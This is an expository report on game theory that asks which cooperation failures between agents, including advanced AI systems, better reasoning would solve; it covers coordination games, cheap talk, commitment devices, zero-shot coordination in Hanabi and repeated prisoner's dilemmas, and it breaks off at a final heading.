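# Which cooperation problems general capability would solve and which it would not

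## The question, the test and four basic games

In a cooperation problem, two or more agents could all gain by acting together but may fail to. The agents can be people, firms, states or computer programs. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road have a small cooperation problem. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists disarmament, climate change and pandemic preparedness among the large ones, with stakes in the trillions of dollars or millions of lives. Most tools for telling cooperation problems apart come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose.

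Failures of cooperation are puzzling because they waste something the parties could have shared. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 10 by fighting, whether it won or not. Fighting is then worth 40 to each country on average, while splitting the territory evenly without a war is worth 50. Confused governments might fight anyway, but it is harder to see why very capable agents, who can make this calculation, ever would.

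One answer is that capable agents will find the gains from cooperation and agree on how to divide them. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a strong version of this view, which Allan Dafoe named the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". It holds that sufficiently advanced artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. Wei Dai, who writes on AI and decision theory, similarly claims that AI systems will coordinate with one another easily. The rival answer is that some failures do not come from poor reasoning, so better reasoning would not fix them. Baumann (2022) takes this side in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*. He regards good bargaining as a distinct skill that does not automatically come with intelligence, and he points to humanity's long record of wars.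 That record is weak evidence by itself, since optimists can attribute the wars to human error.

### The capability test

General capability means skill at predicting, planning, calculating and communicating across many tasks. It does not include any particular goal, so two agents can be equally capable even if one wants peace and the other wants territory.

We can decide between the two answers case by case with a thought experiment, which this report calls the capability test. We imagine that every party reasons much better but has the same goals, private information and available actions, and we check whether the bad outcome disappears. If it does, poor reasoning was the cause. Otherwise, the parties need something besides better reasoning, such as a court, a way to prove what they know, or different goals.

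The condition about available actions matters because some abilities add new actions. An agent that can read another agent's program and see what it will do, or rewrite itself so that it cannot break a promise, is playing a different game, not just playing the old one better. So "more capable agents will cooperate" can mean that they will cooperate because they play the same game better or because they have new moves, and these claims need different evidence. The first depends on how well the agents reason, and the second on whether anyone can build the tools to inspect programs and make promises binding, and whether the agents would adopt them in time.

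### Four games

In each of four standard games, two players, A and B, choose at the same time between two options. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma payoffs come from Baumann.

| Game (first option, second option) | Both take the first | A first, B second | A second, B first | Both take the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure matching (left, right) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
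| Stag hunt (stag, hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Bach or Stravinsky (Bach, Stravinsky) | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy. In symbols, the pair $(s_A^*, s_B^*)$ is an equilibrium if $u_A(s_A^*, s_B^*) \ge u_A(s_A, s_B^*)$ for every strategy $s_A$ open to A, where $u_A$ is A's payoff, and if the same holds for B. An outcome is inefficient if there is another feasible outcome that every party prefers. Baumann uses the stricter standard of Pareto-optimality, which an outcome fails if some change would help one party and hurt nobody. An outcome can be both an equilibrium and inefficient, which is the problem in several of these games.

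In pure matching, two friends need to meet at one of two places and do not care which. Meeting at either place is an efficient equilibrium. The only danger is that the friends choose differently, which happens half the time if each flips a coin. One message about where to go will help them, but studying the payoffs harder will not, because the payoffs give no reason to favour either place.

Hunting a stag takes two people, while anyone can catch a hare alone. If A believes that B will hunt the stag with probability $p$, A's expected payoff is $4p$ from hunting the stag and $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$ from hunting hare, so A should hunt the stag only if $p$ is above one half. Dafoe and colleagues use payoffs with a larger penalty for the lone stag hunter (1 for a joint hunt, −1.2 for hunting the stag alone, 0 for hare), and there $p$ must exceed about 55 percent. Both players hunting hare is an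 inefficient equilibrium, but two perfect reasoners can stay in it indefinitely because each correctly expects the other to hunt hare.

The prisoner's dilemma is worse because A gets one unit more by defecting whatever B does (4 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects). B faces the same payoffs, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. Baumann separates two motives for defecting, greed (the gain from exploiting a cooperator) and fear (the loss from being exploited). The stag hunt involves only fear, which reassurance can remove. The prisoner's dilemma involves both, so A still gains by defecting even when certain that B will cooperate.

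Better reasoning can also undermine cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues consider a prisoner's dilemma that the players repeat for a known number of rounds. In the last round, neither player has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the next-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who can follow this reasoning back only a few rounds may cooperate for most of the game, while players who follow it all the way, and know that the other does too, defect from the first round.

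Bach or Stravinsky has two efficient equilibria, and the players disagree about which is better. A prefers the Bach concert and B prefers the Stravinsky, but each would rather attend the other concert together than their favourite alone. In a third equilibrium, each player goes to their favourite with probability two thirds. They then meet only four times in nine, and each gets an average payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 a player gets from meeting at the other's favourite. If they tossed a coin and both followed the result, each would average 1.5.

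Dafoe and colleagues place situations on a scale from pure common interest to pure conflict. In the wide middle are mixed motives, where interests partly agree and partly clash. Pure matching is a case of common interest, since A and B rank every outcome alike. The prisoner's dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky are mixed. The stag hunt lies between common interest and mixed motives, since the players agree on the best outcome but not on who should be left alone with the stag. Pure conflict is rare among possible games. There are 144 distinct games with two players and two options, counting only how each player ranks the outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. This count covers possible payoff tables rather than real disputes, but Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is uncommon in real disputes too.

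### How new abilities change a game

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of a changed game. A divorcing couple faces a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse may hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know one another's types. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs above, if both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets 3. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer, or plays aggressively without a lawyer, meets aggression and gets 1, and a spouse who cooperates without a lawyer gets 0. Neither spouse gains by switching, so mutual cooperation has become an equilibrium. It became one because each spouse has a new action, hiring someone whose conduct depends on whom the other side hired, and not because either spouse is cleverer than before.

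The theorem generalizes the example to any two-player game with finitely many options. A suitable set of conditional commitment devices, together with joint lotteries, can sustain any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what that player could guarantee against a hostile opponent. Kalai and colleagues call the devices mathematical constructs and leave open whether anything like them exists in real life.

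Promised payments are another such device. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) reports that players who build up promises of payment gradually and within bounds can recover the full gains from cooperation. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma must pay the other 2 if the other cooperates. Mutual cooperation still yields 3 each, because the payments cancel. A lone cooperator now gets 0 + 2 = 2, and the defector gets 4 − 2 = 2. Each player now earns one unit more by cooperating, whatever the other does, so the dilemma disappears. But this works only if the promises are binding. If a player can take the benefit and then refuse to pay, the same problem returns at the payment stage.

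### Six causes of inefficient outcomes

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's series, tried to list every way in which agents with no defects of reasoning could still waste a gain. They model a capable agent as an expected-utility maximizer, which weighs the value of each possible result by its probability and takes the action with the highest total. They judge efficiency "ex post", that is, with everyone's private facts on the table. Their second instalment, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives six causes:

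1. Private information. One party does not know how strong or how willing to fight the other is, gambles that it will back down, and is sometimes wrong. The party with the information cannot or will not reveal it, perhaps because inspectors who count its troops would also learn where its defences are thin.
2. Inability to commit. Everyone would accept a deal, but someone would later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case.
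3. Indivisibility without lotteries. The parties cannot divide the prize, and they have no means of drawing lots for it.
4. Settling on a poor equilibrium. A better equilibrium exists, but the agents are in a worse one, like two hunters who both chase hares.
5. Miscoordination. Each agent aims at an efficient equilibrium, but they aim at different ones, and their choices do not fit together.
6. Fear of agents that punish cooperators. An agent defects outright because it suspects that the other will punish anyone who offers conditional cooperation and will do nothing worse than defect against an open defector.

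They argue by elimination that the list is close to complete. In games without private information, agents with conditional commitments and joint lotteries always have an efficient equilibrium available, by the theorem of Kalai and colleagues. If such a game has none, the agents must lack commitments (cause 2) or lotteries (cause 3). For games with private information, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, prove that an efficient equilibrium is again available if each agent can also reveal its private facts on condition that the other reveals and cooperates. If agents with commitments and lotteries still have none, some agent is not disclosing what it knows (cause 1). If an efficient equilibrium does exist, the agents may be in a different equilibrium (cause 4), or in no equilibrium, because rational agents can be uncertain about one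 another's strategies. If they are in no equilibrium, either they were all trying for an efficient one and missed (cause 5), or at least one of them was not trying (cause 6).

The steps follow from one another, but the proofs behind them rely on strong assumptions: commitments are perfectly reliable, no agent can fake a disclosure, all parties trust the randomizing device, and they start from the same probabilities about one another's private facts. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2022 that such abilities were inaccessible to the systems of the time. This weakens the list less than one might expect, because the argument only needs to show what must be missing when cooperation fails. But it makes the categories very wide. "Inability to commit" has to cover everything short of a perfect promise, from the lack of a court to a contract with one loophole.

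The definitions set two other limits. First, the list excludes errors of calculation. If the agents draw the right conclusions from their evidence, it also excludes misperception, meaning a false belief about another party that the available evidence could have corrected. Second, an outcome counts as inefficient however large or small the loss, so the term covers both a slightly wasteful treaty and a ruinous war, as Clifton and colleagues acknowledge.

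They regard causes 4 and 6 as unlikely. Cause 3 is doubtful for another reason. Kalai and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose to fight for a prize or relinquish it. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, both get 0. No single combination of choices gives both players more than 2. Tossing a coin for the prize is worth 5 to each on average, but the loser is supposed to accept 0 when fighting would get them 2. So if the players can toss a coin, they still have to get the loser to honour the result, which is a commitment problem. If they can't, no available outcome is better for both than fighting, so the fight is not inefficient. Powell (2006) similarly concluded that indivisible stakes are not a separate explanation for war but a commitment problem.

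In *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, DiGiovanni and Clifton divide miscoordination into pure coordination failure, where both agents want the same outcome but miss it (as in pure matching), and the bargaining problem, where the agents prefer different outcomes (as in Bach or Stravinsky). Devices for commitment and disclosure make efficient equilibria available, but they do not determine which one the agents choose.

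### Conflict that is not costly to one party

All six causes presuppose that some outcome is better for everyone than the conflict, but for some goals no such outcome exists. Clifton and colleagues describe a purely spiteful agent, which acts as though its aim were to minimize the other's payoff, and an unforgiving one, which would rather punish forever than accept any settlement but its favourite. A war with such an agent can be terrible for the other side and for bystanders without being inefficient, because the agent loses nothing it values. The capability test does not apply to this case, because there is no overlooked bargain for a better reasoner to find.

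Clifton and colleagues think such extremes are unlikely. They worry more about milder versions, because an agent with some spite or a taste for risk will accept fewer settlements. This leaves less room for error when information or trust is also limited.

These arguments suggest ordering the problems by how much of each one the capability test removes. This ordering is a hypothesis to be examined, since it so far rests only on theory.

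| Problem | Would better reasoning alone remove it? (hypothesis) | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalculation and misperception | Almost entirely | Better evidence |
| Pure matching | Almost entirely, if the agents can talk | A convention |
| Poor equilibrium (stag hunt) | Mostly, if the agents can talk and believe each other | Assurance about what others will do |
| Disagreement over which efficient outcome to choose (Bach or Stravinsky) | Partly | A shared rule for dividing gains, or a lottery that both honour |
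| Private information | Partly: inference improves, but the motive to mislead remains | Disclosure that nobody can fake |
| Inability to commit (prisoner's dilemma, most indivisible prizes) | Hardly at all, and sometimes it makes matters worse | Enforcement or binding devices |
| Goals that leave no outcome all prefer to conflict | Not at all | Different goals, or new options worth more than the conflict |

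## Coordination when everyone wants the same outcome

Game theory has trouble proving that intelligence is enough for agents who want exactly the same thing to get it, though it seems to be. In the game of Hi-Lo, two players each choose High or Low without talking. Each gets 10 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Almost everyone who plays such a game chooses High, but nobody can derive that choice from the standard assumptions about rational players.

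Those assumptions are that each player makes the best reply to what they expect the other to do, and that this is common knowledge (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on). If A believes that B will choose High with probability $p$, High is worth $10p$ to A and Low is worth $1-p$, so High is the better reply whenever $p$ is above 1/11. But the assumptions do not determine $p$. B will choose High if B expects A to, and A has not yet decided. Gold and Sugden (2007) point out in *Theories of Team Agency* that a shared expectation of High would confirm itself, but so would a shared expectation of Low. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses High with probability 1/11 and averages 10/11, which is less than the 1 each would get if both always chose Low.

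A perfect reasoner, A, cannot justify choosing High by treating B's choice as a coin toss, even though this gives High an expected payoff of 5 and Low only 0.5. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, reject this argument because B can follow it too. If it were valid, A would know that B will choose High, which contradicts the even odds that A started from. The argument does work for a player who really believes that the other chooses at random, so models of limited reasoners predict High, and the problem remains only for perfect reasoners. Making them kinder would not solve it, because the two players' payoffs are always equal in Hi-Lo, so the game stays the same however much weight each gives to the other's interests.

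### Team reasoning

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach each developed a theory of team reasoning to close this gap. A team reasoner looks for the combination of actions that is best for the pair, then does their own part in it. Gold and Sugden require three things to be common knowledge: both players think of themselves as members of the pair, both want the pair to do as well as possible, and one combination is uniquely best. Under these conditions, each player should choose High without first having to predict the other's choice.

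An obvious objection is that this changes the question from "What should I do?" to "What should we do?" Gold and Sugden accept that these are different questions. They argue that practical reasoning always presupposes some agent whose success counts, and that a player cannot reason as a separate agent and as part of a pair at the same time. Writers disagree about what should make a player adopt the pair's standpoint. Bacharach thinks it is a matter of psychology and depends on how the player happens to see the situation. Sugden thinks people may choose the pair's standpoint but rationality does not require them to. The philosopher Susan Hurley hoped that a theory of rationality could determine which standpoint to take. Gold and Colman think the obstacles to this probably can't be overcome, because goals already belong to some agent, so there is no neutral standpoint from which to compare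 the individual's goals with the group's.

The objection matters little in Hi-Lo, where a player gives up nothing by thinking as "we", but it matters more in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, a lone cooperator and a defector get 4 between them, while two defectors get 2. So a team reasoner of Bacharach's kind who adds up the two payoffs would cooperate even with a partner who was certain to defect, and would end up with nothing. Sugden's version avoids this by requiring assurance that the other player will cooperate too. The game theorist Ken Binmore rejects the whole approach to the dilemma as "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". Readiness to reason as a team is therefore more than a better way of calculating, because it can change whose success the agent pursues, which the capability test holds fixed.

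Still, the gap Hi-Lo exposes in the theory is hardly a danger in practice. To choose High, A only needs to think that B is more than 9 percent likely to choose it too, and almost any experience of how others play will support that.

### Equally good conventions

When several combinations are equally good, team reasoning does not determine which to choose. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right. Suppose there are $k$ such options and the players have no shared labels for them, as if each saw the same levers in a separately shuffled order. A rule like "take the first one" then selects each lever with probability $1/k$. The players match with probability $k \times (1/k)^2 = 1/k$, whatever rules they use.

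Coordination can be easier when players repeat the game, because they can use their own past moves as precedents. Haller and Crawford (1990) studied this case in *Learning How to Cooperate*. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, give the rule for two players with three options. Each player first picks at random. If they match, which happens a third of the time, they repeat the choice. If they don't, both take the option neither picked. They are therefore certain to match by the second round and can keep matching after that.

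Coordinating is harder with two options than with three. If A chose left and B chose right, they have used both options, so neither stands out. They miss again if both stay or both switch. The rule "do what A did" would work, but they have no way to tell which of them should count as A. They can only each toss a coin every round until they match, which leaves one pair in four uncoordinated after two rounds and one in eight after three.

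Goyal and Janssen find that two players can still fail to coordinate after they have succeeded once. Players who have both chosen left could keep choosing left, or they could alternate between left and right in step. Either plan works if both players follow it, but they will fail to match on some rounds if one repeats and the other alternates. (With three options this problem goes away, because the option they matched on now stands out and the other two are still indistinguishable, so repeating is the only safe plan.) Goyal and Janssen conclude that rational players need some existing convention in order to form a new one.

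Learning from experience does not fully overcome this argument. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who update their beliefs by the rules of probability will eventually predict each other, provided that their initial beliefs do not rule out what the other player actually does. Goyal and Janssen reply that this condition already assumes a convention. Suppose A is sure that B will switch to left at some point but does not know when. If B always plays right, A can watch a thousand rights in a row and still expect left next. No set of beliefs can give a positive probability to every possible strategy, since there are uncountably many. Kalai and Lehrer's condition is strict, though real agents who find the same patterns simple will usually meet it. But "carry on as before" is then obvious to them because they share a sense of what counts as carrying on, which they did not get from the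 game.

### Focal points

In most real cases the options do have labels, and people use them. In Thomas Schelling's example, two people who have lost each other in New York City must guess where to meet. He called the options that stand out to everyone focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) gives a simpler case, in which two people win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. If they chose at random, they would match about once in a hundred tries, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100. The payoffs are the same for every number, so the players can do better than chance only by using what they know about numbers and about each other.

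A brilliant stranger may not have that information. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, mention the American visitor to Greece who hears "ne" for yes and something like "okay" for no. Intelligence will help the visitor notice the mistake sooner, but nobody could work out the Greek for "yes" by reasoning alone. More reasoning does not reliably replace the missing knowledge in language models either. Aharon and colleagues found no clear benefit from it when they gave models similar tasks.

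A focal point doesn't resolve the circular reasoning either. Gold and Colman observe that the fact that an option stands out gives A a reason to choose it only if A expects B to act on that fact too. People usually get past this circularity because they have seen others choose the option that stands out.

### The stag hunt and cheap talk

In the stag hunt, the players know which outcome is best but may not risk aiming for it. Suppose two hunters who both go for hare get 2 each instead of the earlier 1. The other payoffs are unchanged. They get 4 each if both hunt the stag, and if they split up, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. If B hunts the stag with probability $p$, A now expects $4p$ from the stag and $2 + p$ from hare, so the stag is the better reply only if $p$ is at least 2/3, up from one half. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so puts $p$ at one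 half, should go for hare. In Robert Aumann's version, the hunters get 9 each for the stag and 7 each for hare, and if they split up, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets 0. This raises the threshold to 7/8.

It seems the hunters need only talk. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. Farrell and Rabin point out that such messages can still matter a great deal, because the listener acts on them and those actions affect the speaker.

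Whether a listener should believe a statement of intent depends on the speaker's incentives. The statement is *self-committing* if a speaker who expects to be believed would want to carry it out. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Farrell suggested that being self-committing was enough to make a statement credible, while Aumann thought that it had to be self-signaling as well, as Lo (2007) explains in *Language and Coordination Games*. The games so far come out differently on the two tests:

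| Game and message | Self-committing? | Self-signaling? |
|---|---|---|
| Pure matching, "I'll go left" | Yes | Yes, since a false message makes the players miss |
| Hi-Lo, "I'll choose High" | Yes | Yes, for the same reason |
| Stag hunt above, "I'll hunt the stag" | Yes, 4 beats 3 | No, a hare hunter gets 3 instead of 2 if the other believes it |
| Prisoner's dilemma, "I'll cooperate" | No | No |

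Cheap talk solves matching problems and Hi-Lo as long as the players share a language and one of them can speak first. Whether it also solves the stag hunt is disputed. A hunter who secretly plans to go for hare still wants the other to hunt the stag, perhaps because two people chasing the same hare get in each other's way. Hunters will therefore say "stag" whatever they plan to do, and Aumann concluded that neither learns anything new from their agreement. The argument persuaded John Harsanyi, who later dropped the extra axiom he had proposed with Reinhard Selten, that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for all of them.

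A's message can work even if some people with a motive to lie do so, but not if all of them do. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be planning to hunt stag or hare, and that everyone planning to hunt stag says so. If everyone planning to hunt hare also says "stag", B's belief that A will hunt stag stays at one half, below the 2/3 that B requires. If only half of them lie, B's belief after hearing "stag" is $0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3$, which is just enough. Under Aumann's payoffs, the message would work only if no more than one in seven of those planning to hunt hare lied.

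Aumann's argument is also weaker if the speaker has not decided yet. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Farrell's reply that the order of message and decision matters. A hunter who has already set off after hare will still say "stag". But a hunter who speaks before choosing, and expects to be believed, would get 4 from stag and 3 from hare, so it is in their interest to keep their word. Schlag and Vida (2015) also model talk about future plans separately from talk about past actions. Charness regards Farrell's and Aumann's views as both internally consistent, since the outcome depends on whether the players expect messages to be believed. Experiments with people give each side some support. The order mattered in Charness's experiment, while Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found agreements fragile in games with Aumann's structure.

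Talk also depends on a convention. Farrell and Rabin show that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which listeners ignore every message and speakers have no reason to choose one message over another. They think this is absurd between people who share a language, and they are surely right about people, who start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. But that habit comes from a history of using words in the same way, and it does not follow from the definition of rationality.

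### Partners trained apart

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when they paired programs that had not trained together. Researchers often train game-playing programs through self-play, in which a program plays against or alongside copies of itself and improves by trial and error. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied what they call zero-shot coordination, in which such a program has to cooperate immediately with a new partner, with no chance to agree on anything beforehand.

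Hu and colleagues used Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see one another's cards but not their own and can give only limited hints. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners. When the researchers paired agents from separate training runs of the same method, the average fell to 2.52. The agents had developed different private codes, so they scored badly together even though they were not bad at Hanabi. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

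Other-play is a way of training agents not to rely on such codes. The designer first lists the symmetries of the game, meaning the ways to relabel it that change nothing important, such as swapping the colours in Hanabi. During training, the agent's partner follows the same strategy but under a random relabelling. In symbols, the agent looks for the strategy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)),$$

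where $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the strategy, and $J$ is the expected score. A code that depends on red meaning one thing and blue another will now fail most of the time, so the agent learns to do without it.

In a game with ten levers, nine pay 1 to each player if both pull the same one, and the tenth pays only 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the levers that pay 1, but when paired with strangers they match only one time in nine and average 0.11. Other-play picks the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that both players can single out. Good reasoning solves the problem here without any message or shared past, much as the third lever did for Haller and Crawford's players. But it works only if the options differ in some way. If all ten levers pay 1, other-play does no better than chance.

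In Hanabi, other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a training task in which agents predict whether their cards are playable raised the score to 22.07, compared with 17.65 for that task without other-play. Hu and colleagues also tried agents that reason several levels deep about what a partner will do, but none coordinated well with unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues found this unsurprising in hindsight, since the same methods would fail in the lever game.

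Other-play is the best method for each designer if the others use it too, so designers must first coordinate on using it. Even if they do, their agents may fail to coordinate. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) examines a two-round lever game in which players lose a point for a mismatch. Agents that matched in the first round can both repeat their choice or both switch. Other-play rates these strategies as equally good, so two teams could apply it correctly and still produce agents that fail when paired. Goyal and Janssen had described the same choice between repeating and alternating 25 years earlier.

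These agents usually need very little extra information to coordinate. Naming one lever out of ten takes less than four bits, so a single short message is enough if the agents share a language. One earlier success can serve as a precedent. A common training source also works, because copies of one Hanabi agent already share the signaling conventions that separately trained agents would have to guess. In the stag hunt, the hunters must also believe the message. A motive to lie makes that harder, and the motive is stronger in games where a player gains by breaking an agreement even when the other side keeps it.

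## Dilemmas that need enforcement

Consider a prisoner's dilemma with a larger temptation to defect than the earlier one. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

A still does better by defecting whatever B does, but now gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and only 1 by defecting against a defector. The surer A is that B will cooperate, the more A expects to gain by defecting, so trust has the opposite effect to the one in the stag hunt.

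Better reasoning only makes the argument for defecting clearer, since the players have not overlooked or misjudged anything. They do not need to understand each other either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires each player to know only their own payoffs.

Some decision theorists disagree when the players are very alike, because A's choice is then evidence about B's. Suppose A expects B to make the same choice as A with probability $q$, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is worth $3q$ and defecting is worth $q + 5(1-q) = 5 - 4q$, so cooperating is better if $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality, and Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* extends it to civilizations elsewhere in the universe. The usual reply is that A's choice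 does not cause B's, so A should treat B's choice as fixed and defect. Even if Hofstadter is right, his argument depends on the players' similarity rather than their ability, so two brilliant agents with different designs might have a $q$ close to one half and still defect.

The dilemma also arises in larger groups. In a public goods game, four people each have 20 units and decide how much to put into a common pot. Every unit in the pot returns 0.4 to each of the four, including those who put in nothing. If person $i$ contributes $c_i$, their payoff is

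$$u_i = 20 - c_i + 0.4\,(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4).$$

Each unit a member contributes produces 1.6 units for the group but returns only 0.4 to that member, who loses 0.6 whatever the others do.

| People who contribute all 20 | Each contributor gets | Each free rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Two | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| One | 8 | 28 | 92 |
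| None | – | 20 | 80 |

Anyone who stops contributing gains 12 and reduces the other three's combined payoff by 24. Four perfect reasoners who play once will therefore contribute nothing and get 20 each, instead of the 32 each they could have had. Taylor's *The Possibility of Cooperation* describes a traditional argument, based on this problem, that people need a state because rational people will not voluntarily provide themselves with public goods such as social order and defence. Taylor questions whether public goods problems have this form, and asks whether people who meet repeatedly could cooperate without a state even if the problems do.

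### Playing again

Suppose that after each round A and B play another with probability $\delta$. Both use a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other defects and defecting forever after that. A player who always cooperates expects $3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = 3/(1-\delta)$. A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, or $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good if

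$$\delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

This condition is mild, since a game with $\delta = 1/2$ lasts only two rounds on average. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting, neither gains by stopping alone. John Nash described the strategy in the early 1950s, in comments on an experiment by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also saw that a fixed chance of the game ending has the same effect as valuing later payoffs less. If the game continues with probability 0.9 but a player values the next round half as much as this one, the effective $\delta$ is 0.45 and cooperation fails.

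Punishment doesn't have to last forever. If the players return to cooperation after two rounds of mutual defection, the defector gains 2 now and loses $2\delta + 2\delta^2$ later, so $\delta$ must be at least about 0.62 to deter defection. Shorter punishment therefore works only if the players are more patient, and a single round is never enough with these payoffs.

### What breaks repeated cooperation

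A known last round rules out cooperation here if players follow the backward reasoning described earlier. Flood and Dresher's players did not defect throughout their 100 rounds. Nash's explanation was that people cannot reason back that far, but more capable players could. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) prove that a small doubt about the other player's payoffs can also restore cooperation in a long game with a known end. If B might be someone who likes to return cooperation, A has a reason to keep B cooperating until near the end. Players who could read each other's goals perfectly would lose that reason.

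A known ending does less damage to cooperation if the players still have something to lose when they reach it. Suppose A and B play one prisoner's dilemma and then one stag hunt, which pays each player 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. They can agree to hunt stag if both cooperated in the first game and hare if anyone defected. A player who defects then gains 2 in the first game and loses 3 in the second. Threats about how a game will end are central to Benoît and Krishna (1998). But players who are good at negotiating might agree to hunt stag even after a defection, and if they expect this beforehand, the threat won't deter defection.

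The players must also notice breaches. Suppose they cannot see each other's moves, or their own payoffs, as they go. They see only an alarm, which goes off with probability $d$ if one of them defected and with probability $e$ if both cooperated. If they cooperate until the first alarm and then defect forever, cooperation is an equilibrium only if

$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{1 + d - 2e}.$$

A perfect alarm ($d = 1$, $e = 0$) gives the earlier threshold of one half. If the alarm catches half of all breaches and goes off falsely in a tenth of cooperative rounds, the threshold rises to about 0.77. If $d$ is no more than twice $e$, no amount of patience can sustain cooperation. Even when nobody cheats, a false alarm rate of one in ten reduces the value of the relationship to each player from 30 to about 20.5 when $\delta$ is 0.9.

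Adding players makes policing harder but changes the basic incentive only a little. In the four-person public goods game, a version of grim trigger works if $\delta$ is at least $(44-32)/(44-20) = 1/2$. If 40 people share the same total return of 1.6 per unit, the threshold rises only to about 0.62. But if each honest contributor looks like a cheat in one round out of a hundred, a group of four will have a false alarm in about 4 percent of rounds, and a group of 40 in about 33 percent. Ending all contributions in the larger group would also punish 39 people for what one did. The group could fine the offender instead, but whoever imposes the fine bears its cost while everyone benefits, so each member would rather leave the job to someone else. *Economic Games*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that people do often pay to punish free riders, but under the theory so far,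 a self-interested player has no reason to.

Finally, one round may matter much more than the others. Future cooperation is worth 2 more per round than mutual defection, which totals $2 \times 0.9/0.1 = 18$ when $\delta$ is 0.9. The prospect of losing 18 deters a player who would gain 2 from a betrayal, but not one who would gain 20. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of countries under pressure in a pandemic to break agreements on sharing medical supplies. If both sides can see such a round coming, it works like a known last round, and cooperation may collapse well before it.

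### The folk theorem

Grim trigger is one case of a general result called the folk theorem. In Fudenberg and Maskin's version, sufficiently patient players in an infinitely repeated game can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on them. The threats that sustain these payoffs are credible because each player would want to carry them out if someone deviated. With more than two players, the theorem needs a further condition, roughly that the players' payoffs can vary independently. The group can then reward members who carry out a punishment without also rewarding the offender, which gives members a reason to punish.

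The theorem covers bad outcomes as well as good ones. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so the theorem allows any feasible outcome that gives both more than 1. Suppose B cooperates in every round while A defects in every other round, and both threaten to defect permanently if either departs from this pattern. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. If both are patient enough, B will accept this because departing from the pattern would leave B with only 1 per round afterwards. Both defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient they are.

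Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, shows that the theory of infinitely repeated games rules out almost nothing about what an observer would see over any finite stretch of play. The folk theorem shows that patient, intelligent agents can cooperate, but not that they will. Choosing among the many equilibria is a coordination problem, and the agents usually disagree about which one is best.

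### What capability supplies

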